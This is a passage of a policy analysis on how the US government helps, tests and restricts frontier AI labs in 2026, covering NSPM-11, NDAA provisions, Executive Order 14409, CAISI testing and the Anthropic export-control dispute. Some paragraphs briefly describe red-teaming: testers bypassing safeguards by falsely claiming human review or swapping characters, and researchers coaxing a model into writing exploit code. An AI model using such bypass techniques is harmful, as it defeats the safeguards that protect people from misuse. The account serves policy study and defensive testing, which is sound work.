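If the government owned the only SL5 data centers, it would gain power over every lab that needed one. Officials would decide who could go inside, so a lab could lose access to its own model if its researchers failed the vetting. They could also give one lab space before another, or threaten to shut out a company that refused a request. None of this would require a new law if the terms of use allowed it. The administration already controls some model releases informally. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) mainly criticizes the administration for not publishing the framework it uses. Officials with physical control of the strongest models might also use them for their own purposes, and secrecy would make that hard to discover.

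Nevo does not discuss this danger, but his plan allows for ways to reduce it. An outside operator would stand between officials and the labs, as at the national laboratories. That is weak protection, since the government would choose the operator and could replace it. Private ownership would protect the labs better. Nevo says that industry could use the security tools directly, and in the task force's design the lab runs its own secure site. The government could then contribute technology, tests and background checks without controlling the site, although the lab would have to pay for the site.

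Encryption could limit the state's power even in a building it owned. The task force's draft calls for chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, and for two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. If one of the two always worked for the lab, the guards could not run or copy the model on their own, though they could still turn off the electricity. The lab would therefore want a contract that listed the grounds for denying access, let it appeal to a court and allowed it to take its weights elsewhere. The right to move the weights would be of little use without a second secure site under a different owner, and each extra site would need its own guards, inspections and vetted staff.

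## The June 2026 presidential memorandum on securing AI companies

The federal government has so far taken a much smaller step than a national program. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which deals mostly with the government's own use of AI. Government Executive (2026) reported that the memorandum reflected a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting the best models too slowly. One paragraph, section 4(c), also directs officials to help AI companies protect their technology.

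### What section 4(c) orders

The paragraph gives four officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". They are the secretary of defense, the secretary of energy, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the NSA, who is to work through the AI Security Center. They must consult the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, whose April memo on distillation may explain why the paragraph singles out "malicious distillation attacks".

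The memorandum requires the four officials to develop partnerships ("shall") but makes the six kinds of help listed in the paragraph optional ("may"). Under a literal reading, a couple of agreements to send companies occasional warnings would satisfy the order. The text also doesn't define America's "most cutting-edge" AI technologies, so the agencies can decide which companies to approach.

Section 4(c) leaves out some obvious agencies. It gives no task to CISA or to the FBI, which investigates foreign spies in the United States, although the secretary of homeland security and the director of the FBI received the memorandum. The Commerce Department is not among the recipients, although its testing unit, CAISI, already had working relationships with the labs. Agencies are to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", which is weaker than the single lead agency that Mitch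 and colleagues recommended. A lab could still hear from four agencies about the same threat.

### The six kinds of help

The table lists the help that section 4(c) names, with the most likely provider and a question that the public text leaves open.

| Help | Likely provider | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | The NSA and other intelligence agencies | Will labs without cleared staff get useful versions? |
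| Joint AI red-team exercises | The NSA and the Pentagon | Will the testers attack the lab's network or only its models? |
| Personnel vetting | The Pentagon's investigators | Can they check foreign employees, who can't hold clearances? |
| Joint security research | The Energy Department and the NSA | Who pays, and who owns the results? |
| Physical and cyber security of data centers | The Pentagon and the Energy Department | Does the help extend to buildings that a lab rents? |
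| Technical support like that for defense contractors | The NSA | Can a lab without a Pentagon contract receive it? |

The most important question is what the memorandum means by "AI red-team exercises", which it doesn't define. The term could mean tests of a lab's security or of its models. The purpose of the paragraph that uses it suggests tests of security, but agencies that already test models could plausibly count that work as compliance.

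The joint research is supposed to be work that "the private sector cannot undertake alone", which is close to the test that the first arguments for government help have to pass. Tamper-resistant hardware would fit that description better than ordinary software repairs would. The other five kinds of help have no such limit, so an agency could spend its time giving rich companies services they can buy elsewhere.

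The partners do not have to be AI labs. The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the whole chain of AI technology, including chips, cloud services and data labeling, so agencies could use that definition to help a lab's suppliers too. This could close a gap, because the contractors who misused Anthropic's models in 2026 worked for data-labeling companies.

### No new money, powers or duties

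A president can direct federal agencies by memorandum, but only Congress can give them money or new legal powers. Agencies must carry out NSPM-11 within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the partnerships compete with the agencies' other work for funding. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, had officials look for spare grant money, but for tools that find software flaws rather than for these partnerships.

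These limits matter less for intelligence sharing than for vetting. Agencies can already share intelligence with cleared employees, which mainly takes analysts' time. The tailored investigations that would suit a lab's foreign researchers need new legal authority, as Mitch and colleagues pointed out, and the memorandum cannot grant it.

The promise to give AI companies the kind of support defense contractors get has a similar problem. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. Those companies probably qualify for the NSA's free services already. The promise would therefore help labs with no Pentagon work most, but the NSA's authority to help those labs is weakest if the limits Greer described in 2010 still apply.

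Section 4(c) imposes no duties on labs. They can turn down a partnership, or accept the intelligence and refuse the tests. The section also gives them no enforceable rights, because the memorandum rules out lawsuits based on it. A small developer could not sue under section 4(c) if the agencies missed the deadline or helped only its larger rivals.

### How the offer came about

The idea predates the Trump administration's policy. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it made threats to the American AI industry "a top-tier intelligence priority", with more money and staff, according to ASIS International's *How the Biden Administration Memo Affects Private Sector*. Officials had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities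 with those threats in mind, The Decoder reported. The memorandum also directed the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would reveal how a company trains its models.

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked for faster clearances and for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies. OpenAI proposed a broader, voluntary partnership with the federal government that would also spare companies from the growing number of state AI laws. Section 4(c) provides for most of what Anthropic requested, but it doesn't promise faster clearances or address state laws.

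The July 2025 Action Plan recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders. Section 4(c) turned this recommendation into a list of services with a deadline. It also shifted the work toward the military and intelligence side of the government, giving named roles to the NSA and the Energy Department but not to Homeland Security or CAISI.

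The labs may have lost some help when NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum, because the new memorandum's public text doesn't repeat the priority that Sullivan described. Instead, it directs the director of national intelligence to prioritize foreign AI technologies and policies that threaten the United States. That work focuses more on what rivals are building than on what they plan to steal. The two overlap, because an agency that watches a Chinese developer may learn that it has obtained an American method. The older priority may also survive in classified guidance. In explaining the change, the White House complained that Biden's memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and made agencies depend on single suppliers. It did not object to protecting the labs, so both administrations seem to have supported that aim.

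### What Congress has required

Congress had meanwhile passed two relevant provisions, which became law in December 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) counted nearly three times as many AI measures in this act as in the previous year's.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA's AI Security Center to produce what amounts to a playbook against theft by foreign states. The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, and the parts of the supply chain and of model development that would most help a foreign state that gained access to them. It must also describe ways to detect such attacks and recover from them. The NSA may work on this with companies that agree to take part, and may provide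 computing power.

Such a playbook could fill some of the gaps that Mitch and colleagues found in existing standards, such as how to monitor the software that handles the weights. But the section gives the NSA no deadline and doesn't require any company to follow the advice. The agency may also issue the guidance in classified form, in which case labs with no cleared staff couldn't read it. The NSA does not appear to have published the guidance by early December 2026.

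The other provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), will bind some companies. It requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it acquires and to put them into its contracts. The rules will cover model weights, source code, training data and training methods. The strictest requirements will apply to the most capable systems, which interest the strongest attackers, and must protect them about as well as the government protects its own national security systems. This is the closest American law comes to making RAND's higher security levels mandatory.

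Section 1513 covers only technology that the Pentagon acquires. The rules would not apply to a lab with no Pentagon contract or to a lab's unreleased next model, although they could cover code and methods which that model shares with one already in military use. The Pentagon must also weigh the security gained against the slowing of AI development, and officials who fear falling behind China could use that requirement to justify weaker rules. The act required a progress report to Congress within 180 days but set no deadline for the rules.

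Congress may go further than the memorandum. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate on May 20, 2026, would give the AI Security Center additional functions and set up a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. The bill would also let the NSA "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. This could make it easier for the agency to write its own assessments of who is trying to steal from AI labs.

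### What has happened since June

Little is public about how agencies have carried out section 4(c). As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published an agreement, a budget or a staff number, or named any company that had joined a partnership. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex by September 3. If officials finished it on time, it may settle some questions the public text leaves open, such as which agency leads, but outsiders can't tell.

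In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that many conversations were under way with "the frontier model companies", which he did not name, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He was talking mainly about the NSA's wish to obtain and test models, so his remarks are weak evidence of help with the labs' own security. The same month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

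On September 29, four days before the deadline, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's most visible agreement with the industry. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a separate team to check the controls, outside audits and a board committee to oversee all of this. The controls are meant to catch dangerous abilities and models that break into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes no terms on protection against theft, although the companies could ask the same auditors to check it.

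Two new task forces followed. On October 4 the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of one that will deal with consumers and religious groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In November the Justice Department announced its own, to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, Engadget reported. It includes prosecutors, whom section 4(c) had left out. Neither announcement mentioned testing a lab's defenses or vetting its staff.

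*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) provides the best evidence of close contact. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Both sides kept the matter secret for months, so partnerships under section 4(c) could exist without outsiders knowing.

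The same episode suggests that the labs' security had not improved enough to satisfy the government. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the labs still secure themselves. Officials may also have asked for a pause because the results could be dangerous in American hands, but they would have had less reason to ask if they had trusted the labs to protect the work. The assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December also suggest that security had not improved enough, though two months would be too short for any partnership to change much.

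### RAND's four approaches

Section 4(c) closely resembles the weakest of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues compared in 2025. They studied seven sets of American security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They then outlined three ways to hold AI labs to common standards and a fourth that relies on voluntary cooperation. The table gives their ratings. In the last column, "high" means little burden on companies.

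| Approach | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Sparing industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Congress creates a regulator that inspects high-risk developers and can penalize or suspend them | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must meet standards before they can sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by industry | A consortium sets standards, and outside auditors check the companies that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
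| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and may accept intelligence, testing and vetting | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgments based on what made rules work in other industries, because nobody had tried any of the four on AI labs. Mitch and colleagues found that successful systems had a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, more companies left gaps in their security.

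Section 4(c) meets at best part of the first of RAND's criteria. Four officials share responsibility, and the AI Security Center has expertise, but nobody is clearly in charge. It sets no requirements for labs. A red-team exercise would reveal weaknesses only at a lab that had agreed to one, and nothing obliges the lab to fix them. The low rating for security is consistent with RAND's own criteria.

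The policy as a whole will deserve a somewhat better assessment once the Pentagon writes its rules under section 1513. Much like RAND's second approach, those rules would reward good security with contracts. In the meantime, a lab may feel less free to refuse help than the word "willing" implies, because another clause of NSPM-11 has agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. That pressure might lead more labs to participate, but it would also make the help less welcome.

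### Binding rules or voluntary help?

A voluntary scheme leaves out any lab that declines, and a thief needs to succeed at only one lab. Suppose five labs have equally good models and each has a 10% risk of theft in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab's model is stolen is 41%. If four of the labs accept government help that halves their risk, the chance falls to 27%. A law that required the fifth lab to take part would lower it only to 23%.

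The law adds little on those figures, which don't account for how the thief might react. A foreign state that wants a strong model, and doesn't care whose, would turn to the lab that refused help. If this doubled that lab's risk to 20%, the overall chance of theft would be 35%, and the voluntary scheme would lose more than half its benefit. Attackers as patient as an intelligence service probably would react this way, which is a strong argument for rules that cover every leading lab.

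Nevo's point about competition leads to the same conclusion, because intelligence and free tests don't make up for the delay that tight security causes. A secret briefing may convince an executive that the threat is real, but she still has to explain the delay to investors. A rule that slowed all the labs equally would make it easier for her to choose tight security.

Voluntary help is faster than regulation. Agencies can share a warning this week, whereas a new regulator would need a law, a staff and written standards. Section 1513 shows how long this can take even after Congress has acted. The standards for SL4 and SL5 are also unsettled, so a regulator that wrote its rules too early might force labs to spend years meeting the wrong ones.

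Labs may also be more honest with a helper than with a regulator. A security chief who invites a red team wants it to find the worst flaw. If the same findings could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would prefer a narrow test. The electricity industry addresses this by keeping its warning center separate from the staff who enforce its standards, and a regulator for AI labs could do the same.

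The government could enforce security standards and still offer voluntary help. RAND's enforced standards, the toughest of the four approaches, include independent penetration tests by the government, which would need the same testers that section 4(c) offers to labs that volunteer. Briefings would also remain useful because a rule cannot make the NSA share what it knows, although they cannot make a lab rebuild its storage. The low rating is therefore a good reason to doubt that section 4(c) will be enough, but it does not justify withholding the help.

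Joint exercises at two or three willing labs, held before any regulation, could show which defenses stop a skilled team from reaching the weights and give a regulator much better grounds for requiring those defenses. This would work only if the agencies recorded the results in a form that Congress could use, and section 4(c) doesn't require them to report any. The White House looks unlikely to propose legislation soon. Trump called the September accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures might one day become law.

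## Pre-release model testing and the government's dispute with Anthropic

The government offers to help secure AI labs, but it also tests, buys and sometimes restricts their models. President Trump signed the main order on testing, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. It addresses what a model could do to other people's computers, not how well a lab protects its own.

### Executive Order 14409

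The White House order gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop classified benchmarks that measure how well AI models can hack. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

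The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A lab can ask whether a model it is still developing would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. While the government has access, the order provides for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and what officials may do with the model and disclose about it. The order doesn't specify how strong these protections must be, so a lab can't tell whether an agency would guard its model as well as the lab does.

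The order also states that its section on model testing does not authorize a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI models. Technology executives had feared that a voluntary review would turn into a license. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, and that 12 days later Trump signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30. But the order leaves other laws untouched, so officials could still use export controls to stop a release, and they did so ten days later.

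The scheme is also not entirely voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a lab can decline to hand over a model but can't decline the "covered" label, which is based on a benchmark it can't see or contest (Breaking Defense (2026)). Tillipman expects government purchasing to add pressure. An agency could start by giving a higher rating to bidders whose models have been tested, and later buy only from them. Federal security reviews of cloud services similarly began as official guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to the government.

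Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner asked which models it covered. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects that labs don't know when the 30 days begin, what happens when they end, or how to appeal. She notes that encryption export rules long relied on published limits, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A similar public threshold would let a lab predict whether its next model will face a review.

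### CAISI's agreements with five labs

CAISI was testing unreleased models well before the order. It and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined and that the two older agreements had new terms. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

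SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that labs sometimes give CAISI a version of a model with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what it can do. Testers also attack the safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, they got past some by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text, and Anthropic fixed both problems.

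CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and the White House has interfered with it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was its director for four days before losing the job because officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

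### Why testing models doesn't secure a lab

A good result in these tests is not evidence that the model's weights are safe from theft. Shortly before release is also late to decide how well to protect the weights, because a thief could have taken them weeks earlier. The contacts a lab makes through testing may be more useful for security than the results. A lab that already deals with the NSA and CAISI knows whom to call after a break-in, whereas Google had to work that out in the middle of a crisis.

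Testing can also make theft easier by adding another place to steal the model from, though the risk depends on the kind of access. Defense One notes that the NSA could use a model through a service the company controls or run a copy inside a government system. If the agency used the company's service, the weights would stay at the lab, and a thief who broke into the agency could at most steal a password and use the model until the lab noticed. If it ran a copy, the thief could take the weights. One break-in could expose several labs' models if the agency held copies of them all. A version with weakened safeguards would be especially useful to an attacker.

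Labs should therefore prefer to let testers use the model through the lab's own service. Classified benchmarks make that harder, because an agency that sends secret test questions to a company's servers risks revealing them. The more secret the tests, the stronger the reason to move the model into a government building. That building might be safer than the lab, but government agencies can lose secrets too, as the NSA did with its EternalBlue hacking tool.

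### The Pentagon dispute over military use

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the government began during contract renegotiations, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Kanchwala (2026), in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and the development of autonomous weapons. Some defense officials said a supplier that set such conditions could not be trusted in a critical military situation, but Anthropic denied this.

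In February the Pentagon moved to cut ties with Anthropic and told its vendors to do the same. It also labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the administration ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian", and the court temporarily blocked both the label and the wider ban.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's models. In April it was among about 40 organizations with access to Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security, as The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* pointed out.

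The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later approved a new contract between Anthropic and the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The contract reportedly left out the "any lawful use" language and barred the model from processing Americans' data. Anthropic had strong leverage because the intelligence agencies lacked enough of the newest chips to run competing models, while Mythos could run on older ones. A smaller lab, or one with a less useful model, might not have won the same terms.

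### What Mythos found in classified systems

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used Mythos to look for weaknesses in some of the government's most secure computer systems. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said at a hearing on June 11 that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

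An unnamed US official told AP, more cautiously, that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. An intruder may be unable to use a flaw if another defense blocks access to it. The official's account is safer to rely on because Warner was briefly relaying what someone else had told him, but the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

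Even on the cautious account, a private company had helped the government find vulnerabilities in its classified networks. The exercise tested the government's security rather than Anthropic's, and it gave officials a reason to want such models for themselves and to worry about who else could use them.

### The June 12 export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case, they also got it to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

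The government acted quickly after learning of Amazon's report. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received the letter barring foreigners from using either model, which led the company to shut off both for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company supports a power to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to create it, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

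Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to lift the controls, arguing that the restrictions took good tools away from defenders.

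The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the Commerce Department never published the letter, which reportedly relied on rules about foreign military and intelligence users. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argued that existing export law was a poor fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled goods.

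On June 26 the department let selected American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after this change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

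Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a large amount of computing power. Some of this continued earlier work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

Other labs adjusted too. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for official approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls served as a threat to every developer, so a "voluntary" request now has the force of an order.

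### The NSA's wish for every model and the encryption pause

The NSA has its own reasons to want a model early, apart from deciding whether the public can safely have it. Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, also said in August that it wanted "access to all the models". The NSA was already using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, had argued in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One (2026)).

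The most secretive case became public in December, when VandeHei reported that the labs had privately told officials about their encryption research and that the officials had asked them to pause it. The labs believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

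VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared its role to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or say what authority officials had acted under, so outsiders can't tell whether the labs could have refused. A request to pause research goes beyond Executive Order 14409, whose framework concerns access to models before release.

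The secrecy had a plausible purpose in this case, since foreign spies would have learned what to look for from an early announcement. The companies welcomed the NSA's public warning and its advice on replacing vulnerable encryption. But they had volunteered information about their unreleased work, and officials used that information to ask them to stop.

### The clause on ending contracts

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, gives officials another way to pressure a lab. It directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others that run national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also applies to a lab that supplies an agency as a subcontractor.

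One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. An official could read that as forbidding the kind of limits Anthropic wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that observers largely consider the clause a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Another policy forbids unlawful surveillance, so a lab could argue that some limits support the memorandum. The text doesn't define a pattern or say how many incidents make one.

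Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include testing and threat intelligence sharing, so an agency could keep warning a lab about foreign spies after ending its other contracts with the lab. But the agency's head must approve each exception and report it to two White House officials within 30 days. A lab in a public dispute with the administration would therefore depend on an agency head willing to defend the exception to the president's staff.

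### Could the government use a lab's openness against it?

Tillipman describes the government as the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper to federal business, roles that no ordinary customer combines. A lab that let a government team into its network would give this customer a list of its weaknesses.

If an NSA team found that any researcher at a lab could copy the model weights without setting off an alarm, the Pentagon's negotiators could cite the flaw to demand a lower price or fewer limits on military use. The Commerce Department could require another export license, arguing that a thief would take the model abroad. The possibility of either would give the lab's lawyers a reason to narrow the test, even if neither happened.

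The events of 2026 make this fear reasonable. The government shut down a commercial product within days because of one report about a weakness, and gave no written explanation. The removal of CAISI's director shows that a company's quarrel with the Pentagon can affect an agency in another department. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that can block a lab's revenue can extract concessions that have little to do with safety.

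There is no public case, however, of officials using the results of a security test against a lab. Amazon, not a government team, found the flaw in Fable, and the Pentagon dispute arose from contract terms. Officials did not need inside knowledge of Anthropic's network to restrict the company, so refusing a test would not have protected it. A secret report of serious flaws might still have strengthened the government's case, because a judge who blocked a supply-chain label based on a contract dispute might hesitate to block one based on evidence of weak security.

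Some uses of the findings would also be right. If a foreign state could easily steal a model that can hack into power stations, the public would want someone to delay the next, stronger model until the lab had fixed the problem. The objection is sound when officials use a security flaw to win an unrelated argument about price or surveillance, but much weaker when they act on the danger the flaw creates.

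### Written limits, other agencies and private testers

A lab could answer the objection with a contract that names the people who may read the findings, requires the agency to delete them after the repairs, and forbids their use in purchasing or export decisions except to prevent a specific, imminent theft. The NSA reportedly agreed not to process Americans' data with Anthropic's model, which suggests that the government will accept written limits even from a company it is in a dispute with. A contract would also be stronger than the protections promised in Executive Order 14409, which companies cannot enforce in court.

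Breaches would be hard to prove, though. An official who has read that a lab's storage is weak will still know it in a later meeting, and readers of an unexplained letter like the one of June 12 couldn't tell what had influenced the decision. An outside inspector with access to both the findings and the later decision could help, as could a rule requiring officials to give written reasons when they restrict a model.

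Another option is to use an agency with fewer conflicts of interest. For model testing, Tillipman would put CAISI in charge of public standards and have the NSA contribute a confidential annex on threats. A lab could ask for the same division in security tests, with the NSA supplying intelligence but not seeing the results. But every civilian agency that might do this work also has other roles, and they all answer to the same president.

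Private testers, like those that British banks use, would keep government officials out of the labs' networks. The blogger thezvi reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed having the government accredit private organizations to work inside the labs and call in enforcers when a company falls short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess models. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They could plausibly test networks as well.

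The table shows what else might influence each possible tester of a lab's security.

| Tester | Possible conflict |
|---|---|
| NSA | Belongs to the Pentagon, wants the models for its own operations, and decides which are "covered" |
| CISA | Helps to set the classified benchmarks |
| CAISI | Belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls |
| Federally funded research center | Relies on government agencies for its income |
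| Commercial testing company | Relies on the lab for its income |

Every tester on this list faces some pressure. A commercial company might be too gentle with a lab, while a research center might feel obliged to tell its government sponsor more than the lab had agreed to. For a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon, a commercial team with an accreditation it could lose looks like the best choice, provided an intelligence agency briefs the testers and receives only a summary of the results. The lab would benefit less from the NSA's skill, but it would be more likely to let the testers into its most important systems.

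### Can labs capture their overseers?

Critics also have the opposite worry, that close ties give the labs too much influence over the government. SecureWorld points out that labs volunteering for CAISI's tests help define what counts as safe AI, and that rules partly shaped by the companies they cover tend to reflect those companies' interests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government intervention could let only a few models through.

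Anthropic's promises in June show how this could happen without any dishonesty. If a lab supplies the testers' computing power, some of their methods and engineers to sit beside them, the testers may come to see its models as the lab does. They may also hesitate to publish a harsh result that could end the arrangement. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind Executive Order 14409, an opportunity a small developer was unlikely to have.

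That influence had clear limits, since the same company lost access to its own market ten days after Trump signed the order. A lab can have a lot of influence over technical standards but very little over a political decision. Security tests carry some of the same risk, because an agency that helped design a lab's defenses may be slow to admit that they failed. Rotating the testers, as the Bank of England encourages banks to do, would help. So would having a second team that took no part in the original work check whether the repairs worked.
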